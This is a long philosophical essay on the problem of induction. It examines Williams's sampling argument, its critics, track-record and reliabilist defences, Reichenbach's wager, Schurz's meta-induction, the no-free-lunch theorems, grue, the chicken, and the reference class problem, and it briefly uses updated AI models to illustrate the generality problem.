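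Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, reply that it is enough to have no reason to think the sample unrepresentative. Suppose we decide to take ball number 85 from the barrel with 99 red balls, and we can feel the numbers without seeing the colours. This method is not random, since it would pick the same ball every time. But if we know nothing special about ball 85, we should still be 99 per cent confident that it is red. The same holds if we let a dog choose the ball. We would lose our confidence if we knew that someone had trained the dog to avoid red, but the mere possibility of such training should not lower it, because someone could equally well have trained the dog to avoid yellow or blue.

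Williams called the demand for a sample that we know to be unbiased "extortionate and self-contradictory". To know that a sample matches its population, we would already have to know the population, and then we would not need induction. This is a good reply to anyone who demands to know that the sample matches, but a poor one to someone who asks only that every sample should have had the same chance of selection. A pollster who draws names by lottery knows that her method meets that condition without knowing how anyone will vote.

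Campbell and Franklin have a better answer to the milder demand. Someone with a random sample presumably reasons that most large samples chosen at random match the population, so this one probably does too. Williams reasons that most large samples match the population, so this large sample probably does too. Both arguments move from "most" to "this one", so a critic who accepts that move when the sample was chosen at random cannot reject it in general.

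This shows that the form of Williams's inference is respectable, but his premise differs from the pollster's. Her premise is about the samples that her lottery tends to produce. Williams counts every possible set of ravens, including sets that nobody ever had a chance of collecting, and he can treat them all alike only because he knows of no reason to favour some over others.

That attitude is often sensible, as it is with ball 85, but other knowledge can make it unreasonable. *An Argument By Stove* describes an urn with 999 white balls in one compartment and a single black ball in another. A woman knows that 99.9 per cent of the balls are white, but she also knows that she is about to draw from the black ball's compartment, so she would be foolish to expect a white one. Campbell and Franklin accept this kind of case. A probability is relative to what we know, and her knowledge of the compartment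 overrides the percentage.

Campbell and Franklin use the same point to answer an example of Indurkhya's. A sealed room contains a million balls, each black or white. Someone inside passes out one ball at a time through a slot, and we examine it and hand it back. After 3,000 rounds, 95 per cent of the balls we have seen were black. Indurkhya thinks that no rational person would conclude much about the room, since the person inside may be using the same two balls over and over. They agree that we should hesitate, because the arrangement gives us reason to suspect a trick. A simpler reply is that the arithmetic is about sets of 3,000 *different* balls, and we do not know that we have seen that many, so the argument does not apply.

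The same authors explain why scientists randomise some things and ignore others. In a trial of two crop varieties, the statistician Ronald Fisher divided the field into pairs of plots and let chance decide which plot in each pair got which variety, because one side of a field is often more fertile than the other. Nobody randomises the colour of the seed packets. Pollsters question people in different suburbs, but a chemist measuring the specific gravity of a new substance does not repeat the measurement all over the world.

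This is an accurate account of good practice, and it shows that randomness matters because it protects against biases we have some reason to suspect. But Fisher knew about soil from experience, and the chemist knows from experience that physical laws do not vary from one town to the next. In a little-studied field, we may have no reason to suspect a sample only because nobody has looked for one yet.

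Someone who wants to answer Hume cannot use such knowledge. *An Argument By Stove* shows that, without it, even a small suspicion about the sample can upset the result. In its example, a philosopher collects 250,000 birds on a newly discovered planet called Yog and wonders whether a demon has arranged for her to find an unrepresentative set. If she thinks the probability of this is above 1 per cent, she can no longer be 99 per cent confident that her sample matches the population. Most of us would put the probability far lower, but our reason cannot come from the birds, since a careful demon would leave no trace.

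Defenders of Williams often answer that a conclusion can be reasonable without being right. Timothy McGrew defended Williams against objections about randomness in 2001, and Campbell and Franklin say they fully agree with his arguments. In *Internalism and Epistemology*, McGrew and McGrew hold that the solution to the problem of induction depends on the distinction between success and rationality. If white ravens are hiding in the mountains and nobody suspects it, people who conclude that nearly all ravens are black will be wrong, but they may still have reasoned well. This is a good answer to Giaquinto's raven example, but it does not help with the demon, because the sceptic is asking why it is rational to give the demon such a low probability.

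### What we learn by looking at the sample

In 1996 the philosopher Patrick Maher challenged the step from "most samples match" to "this sample probably matches". A sample's composition can itself be evidence that the sample is unrepresentative. The step is most convincing before anyone has looked at the sample. Suppose we know that exactly half of the 100,000 balls in a barrel are black, and we draw 3,000 without looking at them. We should be about 99.9 per cent confident that the proportion of black balls in our sample is within three percentage points of the proportion in the barrel. If we then look and find that 60 per cent of the sample is black, we know that this sample does not match, even though about 99.9 per cent of samples do.

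Williams could reply that we use induction when we do not know what is in the barrel. But the sceptic from the machine example, who gives every possible sequence the same probability, can judge a sample unrepresentative without that knowledge. Suppose she is about to examine 3,000 out of a million ravens, and agrees that her sample will almost certainly match the population. She then finds that 95 per cent of the sample is black. Since she still expects half of the other 997,000 ravens to be black, she puts the share in the whole population at about 50.1 per cent and concludes that hers is one of the rare samples that do not match. She accepts all of Williams's arithmetic and breaks no rule of probability.

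Williams's argument therefore still needs a prior. It works only if the colours we find are not evidence of a bad sample, and whether they are depends on what we believed about ravens before we looked. On Laplace's prior, the same 3,000 ravens make it almost certain that between 92 and 98 per cent of all ravens are black. Philosophers still dispute whether indifference between possibilities supports the sceptic's prior or Laplace's. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, looks for a version of indifference that supports induction, while Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, argues that if indifference supports anyone, it supports the sceptic.

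Oseroff (2017), in *A Brief Response to Dr Eugene Earnshaw*, lists Maher among several critics who think that the sampling argument proves too much. The best-known way to show this uses the word "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. Here, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald that people have observed so far is green, and therefore also grue.

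In most large samples of emeralds, the share that is grue matches the share in the population, and the same is true of the share that is green. Williams's reasoning therefore seems to show both that nearly all emeralds are green and that nearly all are grue. These conclusions conflict if many emeralds will remain unobserved until 2050, because an emerald not observed by then is grue only if it is blue.

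A defender would surely be right to say that our sample is a bad one for judging grueness, since it contains only emeralds observed before 2050. But this means that the date of observation matters for grueness and not for greenness, and we cannot learn that by counting samples, because the count is the same for both.

### Samples that contain no future cases

We usually want to know about the future, and every sample we have comes from the past. In his 1948 review of Williams's book, Everett Nelson distinguished cases in which we could have picked any member of the population from cases in which some members were out of reach. Millican develops this objection, arguing that Williams's arithmetic applies to samples from the whole population but not when we sample one part and draw conclusions about another.

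If a barrel holds 100,000 balls and we can reach only the top half, fewer than one in 10⁹⁰⁰ of the possible samples of 3,000 come entirely from the part we can reach. About one sample in a thousand may be unrepresentative, which is a far larger group. Every sample we can reach could therefore be unrepresentative, even if 99.9 per cent of all possible samples match the barrel.

*An Argument By Stove* replies that a selection can be fixed in one respect and random in another. Suppose someone fills a tube with 100 white balls in single file, draws a number from 1 to 100 from a hat, and paints the ball in that position black. We then take the ball at one end. We know which position our ball will come from, but we should still be 99 per cent confident that it is white. Similarly, we might know that our sample consists of the earliest days in a long series and still have good reason to think it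 representative, provided a random process had determined which samples are unrepresentative.

This refutes the claim that a sample without future cases can *never* be evidence about the future, but it does not show that our samples are such evidence. In the example we know about the hat, but we know of nothing similar that settles when nature will change, and the paper does not claim that we do.

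Indurkhya argued that conclusions about ravens over a long period, say from 8000 BC to AD 12,000, require a sample spread evenly across that period. Campbell and Franklin ask what could justify this requirement. Reason alone, they argue, does not show that ravens living close together in time are less representative than ravens living far apart. If experience shows this for some subjects, we have a reason to be careful with those subjects, as the sampling argument already allows. They think experience mostly shows the opposite. The colour of swans varies from place to place, but grass has stayed green and snow white, and nobody has ever observed the law of gravity change.

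This advice about when to worry is sound for people who already trust experience, but it cannot answer Hume, because the fact that past samples were a good guide to what came after them is itself a fact about the past. Without that record, Campbell and Franklin can only claim that we have no reason to think the future will be different. The sceptic will reply that we have no reason to think it will be similar either. The arithmetic does not favour either side, since it allows every reachable sample to be a bad one, so Millican's objection succeeds on this point.

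### The population sampled

Even if the replies to all these objections succeeded, the argument would support conclusions only about the population from which the sample came. The philosopher's 250,000 birds are a sample of the birds living on Yog in 2050. If nearly all the birds in the sample are black, the argument gives her a reason to believe that nearly all the birds on Yog then are black. That population doesn't include the birds of another planet or the birds that will hatch on Yog in 2060. None of the samples she counted contains any of those birds, so the count has no bearing on their colour.

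She could try to include the later birds by describing her catch as a sample of all the birds that live on Yog between 2050 and 2060. This would be true, but her whole sample would come from the first year, like the balls from the top half of the barrel. Campbell and Franklin give a similar example of 1,000 orange birds that turn out to come from a valley where every bird is orange, whatever colour birds are elsewhere. The 1,000 birds are still an excellent sample of the valley's birds.

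The philosopher David Hitchcock argues that reasonable extrapolation typically relies on a lot of specific background information, though not necessarily on a general assumption that nature is uniform. On Yog, this information might be that the birds inherit their colour from their parents and that nothing in their surroundings is changing. If she knew this, she could reasonably expect the birds of 2060 to be black too. But she could not learn it by counting black birds in 2050, and catching more birds that year would not be a substitute for it.

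## Whether a record of success justifies trusting a method

Most people, if asked why they trust arguments from experience, will answer that such arguments have worked. Engineers have used them to build bridges that still stand, and astronomers have used them to predict eclipses to the minute. Hume meant his charge of circularity to rule out this answer. Some philosophers think the circularity is harmless, and others have looked for a weaker claim that a good record could establish without circular reasoning.

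### Testing a rule by using it

In the 1950s the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite and Max Black, one of Williams's critics, argued that we can learn something about induction by applying it to its own record. Black began with the rule that if most of the A's we have examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B, we should infer that the next A will probably be B. People have often used this rule with true premises, and in most of the examined cases the conclusion was also true. The rule itself therefore lets us infer that its next conclusion from true premises will probably be true too.

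Black's argument is rule-circular, which means that we must already follow the rule to get from the premise to the conclusion. Wesley Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, agrees with Black that the argument does not make the ordinary mistake of assuming its conclusion, which Salmon calls premise-circularity. Mathematicians made that mistake for about two thousand years when they "proved" Euclid's fifth postulate from the other four by relying on an extra assumption equivalent to the fifth. Black's premise, by contrast, is only about past uses of the rule, and his conclusion is about a future one.

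The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* retells Lewis Carroll's dialogue about the difference between a premise and a rule. A Tortoise grants Achilles that p is true and that p implies q, but will not conclude q. Achilles persuades him to grant a further premise, that if p is true and p implies q, then q is true. The Tortoise still will not conclude q, and adding more premises of this kind does not help. Every argument needs a rule that is not one of its premises, so we cannot fault Black merely for relying on a rule.

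Salmon objects that the same defence works for a bad rule. Someone who bets against past patterns infers, when most A's have been B, that the next A will probably not be B. He has usually been wrong, so by the same rule he infers that he will probably be right next time. His premise is true and his argument is rule-circular in the same way as Black's, yet he and Black make opposite predictions about the next flame. Salmon also imagines a crystal gazer who checks his method by looking into the crystal, where he sees that crystal gazing will do well and that science will have a run of bad luck.

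Black replied that we have independent reasons to reject the contrary rule. But then his argument can help only rules we already have some reason to trust. Black accepted this and did not claim to answer Hume. He thought someone who already considered a rule fairly good might discover, by using it, that it was better than she had supposed. David Papineau, who defends a similar argument, says that it is "not supposed to do very much" and treats it as a check on whether our beliefs are consistent.

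The check has some value because induction could have failed it. If most past inductions had gone wrong, a person who used Black's rule would have had to expect the next one to go wrong too. The man who bets against patterns grows more confident when he fails, and success would make him expect to fail. The two rules differ in this way, but the difference will not persuade a sceptic, who wants to know why a bad record should count against a rule at all.

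Howson found a further difficulty by adapting Goodman's "grue". Call an inductive inference "ring" if someone has checked it and it was right, or if nobody has checked it and it is wrong. Most of the inferences that people have checked were right, so most of them were also ring. By the rule, most inductive inferences are therefore ring. But people have checked only a small share of all inductive inferences, and any unchecked inference that is ring is wrong. The same record and rule therefore also lead to the conclusion that most inductive inferences are wrong. Someone who defends Black must say that we may project "right" but not "ring", but the record gives no reason to do so, as with "green" and "grue".

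### Justification without proof

Black's critics assume that a rule's results are worth believing only if we can show that the rule is reliable. Reliabilists reject this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes reliabilism as an approach that emphasises whether the process behind a belief tends to produce true beliefs. On the best-known version, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot prove that the process is reliable. For example, a small child who recognises her mother has a justified belief, although she knows nothing about the accuracy of human vision.

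Ramsey thought that our trust in inductive arguments is reasonable because the world is such that they lead on the whole to true opinions. He admitted that only induction can tell us this, and compared induction with memory, since an experiment on the accuracy of memory is useless unless we remember the results. Howson replies that the comparison fails, because one person can test another's memory, and a machine could record the results.

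In 1984 the American philosopher James Van Cleve worked the idea out in more detail. Suppose I notice that most of my past inductive inferences from true premises had true conclusions, and I infer that most inductive inferences from true premises do, which means that induction is reliable. If induction is reliable, I have reached this belief by a reliable process from a premise I am justified in believing, so the belief is justified, even though I did not know beforehand that induction is reliable.

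This defense works only if inductive inference is sound. Howson objects that its soundness was the question, and that an argument that assumes its own soundness gives no support for it. Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher of science in Düsseldorf, adds in *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) that a person who bets against patterns can make the same kind of conditional claim, that if induction fails, his own circular argument gives him a justified belief.

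In one such world, events alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. Someone who always predicts whichever event has been more common so far, or 1 if there is a tie, will be wrong every time, while someone who always predicts the opposite will be right every time. A more observant person would notice the alternation and predict it by ordinary induction, so the example counts only against a very simple inductive rule. But it is enough to support Schurz's point that success depends on the sequence, and we have seen only the beginning of ours.

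Van Cleve's best defence is that deduction seems to be in the same position, since we cannot persuade Carroll's Tortoise that a deductive rule is sound without using deduction. Howson answers that any given deductive rule has independent support. Logicians have devised complete systems of deduction that share no rules, so they can prove a rule sound without using it. This is an advantage, but a smaller one than Howson suggests, because the proofs are still deductive and would not help someone who doubted all deduction at once, as the sceptic doubts all induction.

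The philosopher Job de Grefte observes that theories of this type commonly dissolve the problem of induction. They do so by changing what a justified belief requires. If Van Cleve is right, a farmer may be justified in expecting spring even though no one can answer Hume. But people cannot use reliabilism to choose between two forecasting methods. They need to know which method is reliable, and reliabilism implies only that if a method is reliable, its users have justified beliefs.

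### Which process has the record

A reliabilist also has to say which process produced a belief. Suppose a man glimpses a shape in a tree at dusk and comes to believe it is an owl. We could call the process eyesight, eyesight at dusk, identifying owls by their outline, or this man's identification of owls by their outline, and each has its own success rate. If we describe the process so narrowly that it covers only this one belief, the rate is either 0 or 100 per cent, and if we call it eyesight, the rate is a poor guide to identifying owls at dusk. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Anyone who appeals to a track record faces it, reliabilist or not, because they have to say which process the record is for.

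The problem is acute for AI models because developers replace them often. Suppose a shipping company has used a model for a year to predict which deliveries will be late, and 940 of its 1,000 predictions were right. The developer then releases an updated version under the same name. If the process is defined as "the product with this name", the record contains 1,000 cases. If it is defined as "this set of trained parameters, with these instructions", the record contains none. If it is defined as "models that this developer has trained in similar ways", the record may include many thousands of cases, some from products the company has never used.

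The 1,000 predictions fit all these descriptions, so the company cannot use them to choose among the descriptions. It needs to know whether the update changed anything the accuracy depended on. If the developer changed only the screen layout, the old record is as good evidence as before. If the developer retrained the model, the record is evidence about the new version only to the extent that we have reason to think retraining preserved what made the old one accurate. A company that lacks such a reason can run both versions on the same deliveries for a month and compare them. Even an unchanged model may in effect become a different process if the company starts using it in a new country.

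In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek develop a version of reliabilism for computer simulations so complex that nobody can follow every step from the inputs to the result. They argue that we can still gain knowledge from such a simulation if it is a reliable process, a view they call computational reliabilism. They identify four sources of evidence for reliability: checks that the program solves its equations correctly and fits measurements, tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert judgement.

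Durán and Formanek think that much of this extends to other uses of computers, if people have suitable methods for establishing reliability. When a model is updated, the list helps separate evidence that the company can collect afresh from evidence it inherits. Engineers can repeat the checks and tests on the new version, but someone has to argue that the old version's history of use carries over. For a simulation of airflow, the argument may be that both versions solve the same equations, which physicists have tested separately. Developers of AI models usually have no such equations, so the inherited record deserves less weight unless fresh tests agree with it.

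### Reichenbach's wager

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, accepted in 1938 that nobody can show induction to be reliable, but argued that we should use it anyway. He compared us to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could. Salmon and others called this argument a "vindication" of induction to distinguish it from a justification.

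Reichenbach wanted to find the limiting frequency of an event, which is the share that its occurrences approach as observations continue without end. Under his straight rule, we posit that the long-run share is the share observed so far. If 510 of the first 1,000 births are male, we posit 0.51 and revise the figure as births accumulate. If there is a limit, the posits will eventually come as close to it as we like and stay that close, because that is what it means for the observed share to have a limit. If there is no limit, no method can find one, so induction will succeed if any method can.

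Reichenbach's argument is mathematically correct, but it supports far too many rules. One such rule is to posit 1/2 until we have made a million observations, and the observed share from then on. It reaches the same limit as the straight rule. After a thousand hot flames and no cold ones, the straight rule gives 1 for the share of hot flames and the other gives 1/2, and the argument does not favour either. Reichenbach recommended the straight rule as simpler to handle and less risky. But simplicity is a convenience, and it is hard to see how he could show that the risk is smaller without assuming something about how early observations relate to later ones.

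A limiting frequency places no restriction on any finite stretch of events. A million successes are compatible with a limiting frequency of 0. Everyone who uses induction does so in the short run, and the vindication provides no guidance there.

Some methods can also succeed when the share of an event has no limit. Schurz describes a sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The share of 1s is 1/3 after three events, 5/7 after seven, 1/3 again after fifteen and 21/31 after thirty-one, and it never settles. But anyone who notices the doubling can predict every event. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, considers this kind of objection the most destructive, and adds that we cannot rule out a clairvoyant who simply sees what is coming.

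Reichenbach answered that we would discover the clairvoyant's gift only by noticing that her predictions kept coming true and expecting this to continue, which is induction again. He did not develop the idea, and it does not show that the straight rule would predict events as well as she does. But it does suggest that we could apply induction to forecasters instead of events.

Reichenbach compared people who rely on induction to a man who casts his net in an unexplored sea because he will certainly catch nothing if he does not. A later edition of the encyclopedia's *The Problem of Induction* reports Marc Lange's reply that this assumes the man has nothing to lose by casting the net. If he might lose his boat, he may do better not to cast it, even though he will then certainly catch nothing.

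### Weighing forecasters by their records

Schurz calls the use of induction on events "object-induction" and its use on methods of prediction "meta-induction". A meta-inductivist looks at all the forecasters she has access to, whether scientists, clairvoyants or computer programs, and bases her own forecast on theirs and on how well each has done.

The simplest way to use a record of success is to copy whichever forecaster has the best one, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls following the leader. This can fail badly. Suppose one forecaster predicts rain every day and another predicts dry weather every day, and we copy the first when they are tied. If four days are dry, rainy, dry and rainy in turn, each forecaster is right twice and we are never right, because we always copy the one that is about to be wrong.

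We can avoid this by averaging the forecasts, giving more weight to sources with better records. The average is a probability, such as a 60 per cent chance of rain, so we need a way to score probabilities. We define the loss as the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. A 60 per cent forecast then has a loss of 0.4 if it rains and 0.6 if it stays dry.

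Schurz weights each forecaster by how much better its success rate has been than the meta-inductivist's own. A slightly different rule, from the branch of machine learning on which he draws, is easier to calculate. Suppose we have a weather model and an old almanac, and plan to forecast for 100 days. Both begin with a weight of 1, and each wrong forecast multiplies a forecaster's weight by 0.79. This is how the first four days might go:

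| Day | Model | Almanac | Weights (model, almanac) | Our chance of rain | Weather | Our loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | dry | 1, 1 | 50% | rain | 0.50 |
| 2 | dry | rain | 1, 0.79 | 44% | dry | 0.44 |
| 3 | rain | dry | 1, 0.62 | 62% | dry | 0.62 |
| 4 | rain | dry | 0.79, 0.62 | 56% | rain | 0.44 |

We have lost 2.0 in four days, while the model has lost 1 and the almanac 3. This is an unimpressive start, but mathematicians have proved a limit on how far we can fall behind. With K forecasters and n days, and the multiplier chosen to suit both numbers (0.79 suits two forecasters and 100 days),

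our average loss ≤ the best forecaster's average loss + √(ln K / 2n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For two forecasters and 100 days, the last term is about 0.059. If the model is wrong on 20 of the 100 days and the almanac on 50, our total loss will be at most about 25.9. Over 10,000 days, with a multiplier to match, the term falls to about 0.006. Adding forecasters costs surprisingly little, since with a thousand of them the term is still only about 0.019 over 10,000 days.

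The proof compares the total weight of all the forecasters with the weight of the best one. Whenever we do badly, forecasters who held much of the weight must have done badly too, so the total shrinks. If we kept losing much more than the best forecaster, the total would eventually fall below that forecaster's weight, which is impossible because the total includes it.

This reasoning assumes nothing about the weather. The guarantee holds for every possible sequence, including one chosen by a demon who knows our method, and it needs no prior over sequences of events. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) describes the Bayesian answer to Hume, which does depend on a prior, as the example of the untried machine showed.

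### What the guarantee does not cover

In the abstract of his talk *The Optimality of Meta-Induction* (UC Irvine, 2024), Schurz concedes that Hume's objections to any non-circular proof of induction's *reliability* have force, and he claims only that meta-induction is optimal. If all the available forecasters predict badly, anyone who uses meta-induction will too. In *Meta-Induction* (2020), he allows that in a world hostile to induction it may be merely the "best of a bad lot".

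We also learn nothing about the next case from the guarantee. Suppose the model has been right for 99 days and the almanac wrong on 50 of them. The almanac's weight is now less than one hundred-thousandth of the model's. If they disagree on day 100, we will be almost certain that the model is right. If the almanac is right instead, we will lose almost 1, the maximum. That would add only about 0.01 to our average loss over the 100 days, so the guarantee would still hold.

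This is tolerable for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because no single day matters much. It is much less reassuring if the next case is a dam that may burst. The theorem scores every case on the same scale, so a mistake that does more harm than all the earlier successes did good counts as one bad day. Someone who must act also cannot average her options as she averages forecasts, because she must either evacuate the valley or leave people in it. She could choose at random in proportion to the weights, but the guarantee would then hold only for her expected losses.

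The second stage of Schurz's argument is meant to support ordinary induction. Meta-induction is optimal, and a meta-inductivist should now favour forecasters who learn from experience, because they have so far done better than clairvoyants and crystal gazers. Schurz holds that this appeal to past success is not circular, because the mathematical justification for meta-induction does not rely on it.

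Sterkenburg thinks this goes a long way but needs qualifying. Scientific methods must have done not just better than their rivals, but so much better that they now have nearly all the weight. He also argues that the result supports following scientific methods *for now*, not adopting them as a policy. If the clairvoyants began to do well tomorrow, the meta-inductivist would gradually shift weight to them, while an ordinary inductivist would carry on as before. Both points seem right, and the second seriously limits the argument, since Hume asked why we should expect the connection between flame and heat to last.

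In a follow-up paper, Sterkenburg argues that Schurz also needs a notion of optimality that applies to a growing pool of methods. The basic theorem covers a fixed list of forecasters, but people keep inventing new ones. An updated AI model is one example, and deciding whether to count it as a new forecaster or as the old one under the same name raises the generality problem again.

Another complaint is that scientists look for general laws as well as forecasts. Schurz (2024) addresses this in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*.

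### No free lunch

In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert proved results that seem to rule out justifying trust in a method by its past success. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with an example in which we predict each morning for three days whether our oatmeal will be tasty, using only our experience of the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. The rule "always predict tasty" makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one. Every other rule has the same distribution of mistakes, whether it predicts that past patterns will continue or that they will reverse. This is because, for any fixed rule, each of the eight possible patterns of hits and misses occurs in exactly one history.

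So if all eight histories are equally probable, every rule will be wrong half the time on average. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he imagines two scientists with the same favourite algorithms. Both compare the algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing each on data held back from its training. The first scientist then uses the algorithm that did best, and the second uses the one that did worst. Wolpert says that we have no a priori basis for preferring the first scientist's hypothesis.

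The theorem does not contradict the guarantee for meta-induction, because the guarantee compares us with the best forecaster in each history, while the theorem averages over all histories. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather for 100 days. Our total loss will average 50, and so will each forecaster's. If one forecaster always predicts rain and the other always predicts dry weather, the luckier of the two will be wrong on only about 46 days, so we will finish about 4 behind, within the limit of 5.9. Averaging the forecasters' predictions protects us in the histories where a forecaster we might have trusted does terribly, but we do less well in the histories where that forecaster would have been nearly perfect.

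Schurz replies that Wolpert's assumption that all histories are equally probable is a strong bias. The sceptic who gave equal weight to every sequence of trials made the same assumption. Extended to endless sequences, it implies with probability 1 that each outcome occurs half the time and that no computer program could generate the sequence. Someone who adopts it is therefore certain in advance that the world is irregular.

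Wolpert had anticipated a similar objection. He argued that other ways of weighting the histories are as likely to favour one algorithm as another, and that anyone who trusts an algorithm must show that the true weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that averaging over weightings only repeats the disputed assumption at a higher level, and that Wolpert must first justify assigning probabilities to whole histories of the world. A weaker result holds without his assumption. Any rule that predicts from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well.

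They think this weaker result does little harm, because most standard algorithms need a model as well as data. A model here is a set of hypotheses to choose from. Suppose we want to predict house prices from size, and our model is the set of all straight lines. A common method is to pick the line with the smallest errors on past sales. If some line predicts prices well, this method will find one that is nearly as good once we have enough sales, whereas picking the line with the largest errors will not. We can therefore prove that one method is better than the other relative to a model, although we cannot prove that house prices follow a line. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), Sterkenburg adds that we cannot absolutely justify choosing a simple set of hypotheses either, since every set is bad in some situation.

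This is a better account of how people use records than either Black's or Wolpert's. An estate agent who trusts her line relies on the belief that size will matter to next year's buyers roughly as it did to last year's, not on the principle that nature is uniform. But the proof depends on that belief as well as on the choice of lines, because it assumes that future sales come from the same source as past ones. If a new railway station opens and small flats near it become the most expensive homes in town, her method will still have found the best line for the old sales, but that line will predict the prices of those flats badly.

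She can support the belief with other evidence, such as what buyers say they want, but that evidence will depend on further assumptions. Hume's circle then becomes a regress. Samir Okasha finds this less troubling, because each assumption is limited and we can test it, whereas nobody can test the claim that nature as a whole is uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this answers the sceptic, but they think it brings the problem closer to the one people face in practice. Someone predicting next year's prices, for example, needs to know whether anything buyers care about has changed.

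## Which past cases are evidence about a new one

An estate agent's past sales may show that prices rose with floor area, with house number and with the length of the street's name, but only the floor area pattern is worth extending to next year's sales. So someone who trusts induction in general still has to decide which patterns to extend and which past cases to compare with a new one.

### Green and grue

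The instances of a generalisation naturally seem to support it. According to the reference entry *Goodman, Nelson Henry*, people tacitly follow a rule of this kind: if n per cent of the observed Fs were G, we may infer that n per cent of the remaining Fs are G. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that this rule leads to contradictory predictions, though critics used the word against Williams and Black.

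As before, an emerald is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a University of Notre Dame handout, uses the present moment instead of 2050. An emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a miner finds in 2049 remains grue after 2050, while an emerald that stays in the ground until 2051 is grue only if it has been blue all along.

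If people have examined 1,000 emeralds and all were green, the rule predicts both that the first emerald anyone finds after 2050 will be green and that it will be grue, and therefore blue. Each prediction has 1,000 supporting instances and no exceptions.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. He invented a second word, "bleen", for anything blue that someone observes before 2050 and anything green that nobody observes before then. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define our word "green", as "grue if someone observes it before 2050, and bleen otherwise".

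The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* concludes that learning by induction requires distinguishing projectible from non-projectible predicates. A predicate is projectible if its observed instances support the expectation of further instances. Goodman's test was entrenchment, which depends on how often people have used a predicate in past predictions. People have predicted countless times that things will be green and hardly ever that they will be grue, so on Goodman's test we should prefer the prediction of green when the two conflict.

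*Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that entrenchment is not an adequate solution, and it has obvious weaknesses. Entrenchment is a fact about how people speak rather than about emeralds. Astrologers have used the sign Leo to predict people's character for some two thousand years, and this hasn't made the sign a better guide. Entrenchment is also least helpful in new subjects. When the Curies coined "radioactive" in 1898, nobody had yet used the word to make predictions. Goodman let new words inherit entrenchment from related older ones, but someone has to judge which older words are related.

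The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that the problem with "grue" lies in how our emeralds came to be grue, not in the word itself. They are grue only because people found them before 2050. If nobody had, they would still have been green, and so not grue. In general, if our cases have a property only because of some feature that the new cases lack, they are no evidence that the new cases have the property. A diner who has seen only cooked lobsters should not expect live ones to be red, because boiling turned hers red.

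This is more convincing than entrenchment, but it relies on more than counting cases. We couldn't learn by counting lobsters or emeralds that boiling changes a lobster's colour, or that looking at an emerald doesn't change its colour.

### Why the chicken was wrong

Farm animals learn to expect food from whoever usually feeds them. Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, describes a man who has fed a chicken every day of its life and "at last wrings its neck instead". He says a subtler idea of how far nature is uniform would have helped the chicken.

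An invented example shows where the hen's reasoning fails. Suppose that half the hens on a farm are layers and half are table birds. The farmer feeds them all every day, but kills the table birds on the morning of their hundredth day. A hen that has had 99 daily meals and uses Laplace's rule of succession will give the next meal a probability of 100/101. Someone who knows how the farm works, but not which kind of hen this is, will give it 1/2.

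The difference arises because both kinds of hen were certain to get 99 meals. By Bayes's theorem,

P(table bird | 99 meals) / P(layer | 99 meals) = [P(99 meals | table bird) / P(99 meals | layer)] × [P(table bird) / P(layer)].

The fraction in the first square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. Here it is 1 divided by 1, so the odds don't change. The meals were strong evidence that the farmer feeds the birds he keeps, but they weren't evidence about which birds he would keep.

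To predict its future, the chicken needed to know why the farmer was feeding it, or to have watched earlier flocks and seen half the birds disappear on their hundredth morning. Those birds were better evidence about its future than its own past was. Being less confident in general would not have helped it much.

### One case in two classes

A city hires a contractor to dig a railway tunnel and wants to know how likely the work is to finish late. Of 100 earlier railway tunnels in the region, 80 finished late. Of the contractor's own 100 past jobs, most of them roads and offices, 30 finished late. The new job belongs to both classes, so the city could put the chance of finishing late at 80 per cent or 30 per cent.

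These rates do not determine the one the city wants, which is the rate for this contractor's railway tunnels. If the contractor has dug ten, all or none of them might have been late, and either is consistent with the totals. If the contractor has dug none, no such rate exists.

Hájek (2007) describes the general difficulty in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. We can classify the same event in different ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics, which would favour the ten tunnels. But ten cases give only a rough rate, and the city could narrow the class again to tunnels through clay, or tunnels begun in winter, until hardly any cases remained.

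Philosophers usually regard this as a problem for those who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues that versions of the other main interpretations, including logical probability, have their own forms of it. Stove could reply that P(h | e) is always relative to stated evidence, and that e can include both the tunnels and the contractor's record. That removes the ambiguity, but the city still has no probability to use until someone decides how much each record should count.

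The choice of reference class also lets people cheat. According to the forum post *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, we can almost always choose a class that gives the result we want. Its example is a friend, Josh, who is male, likes jazz and was born in Germany.

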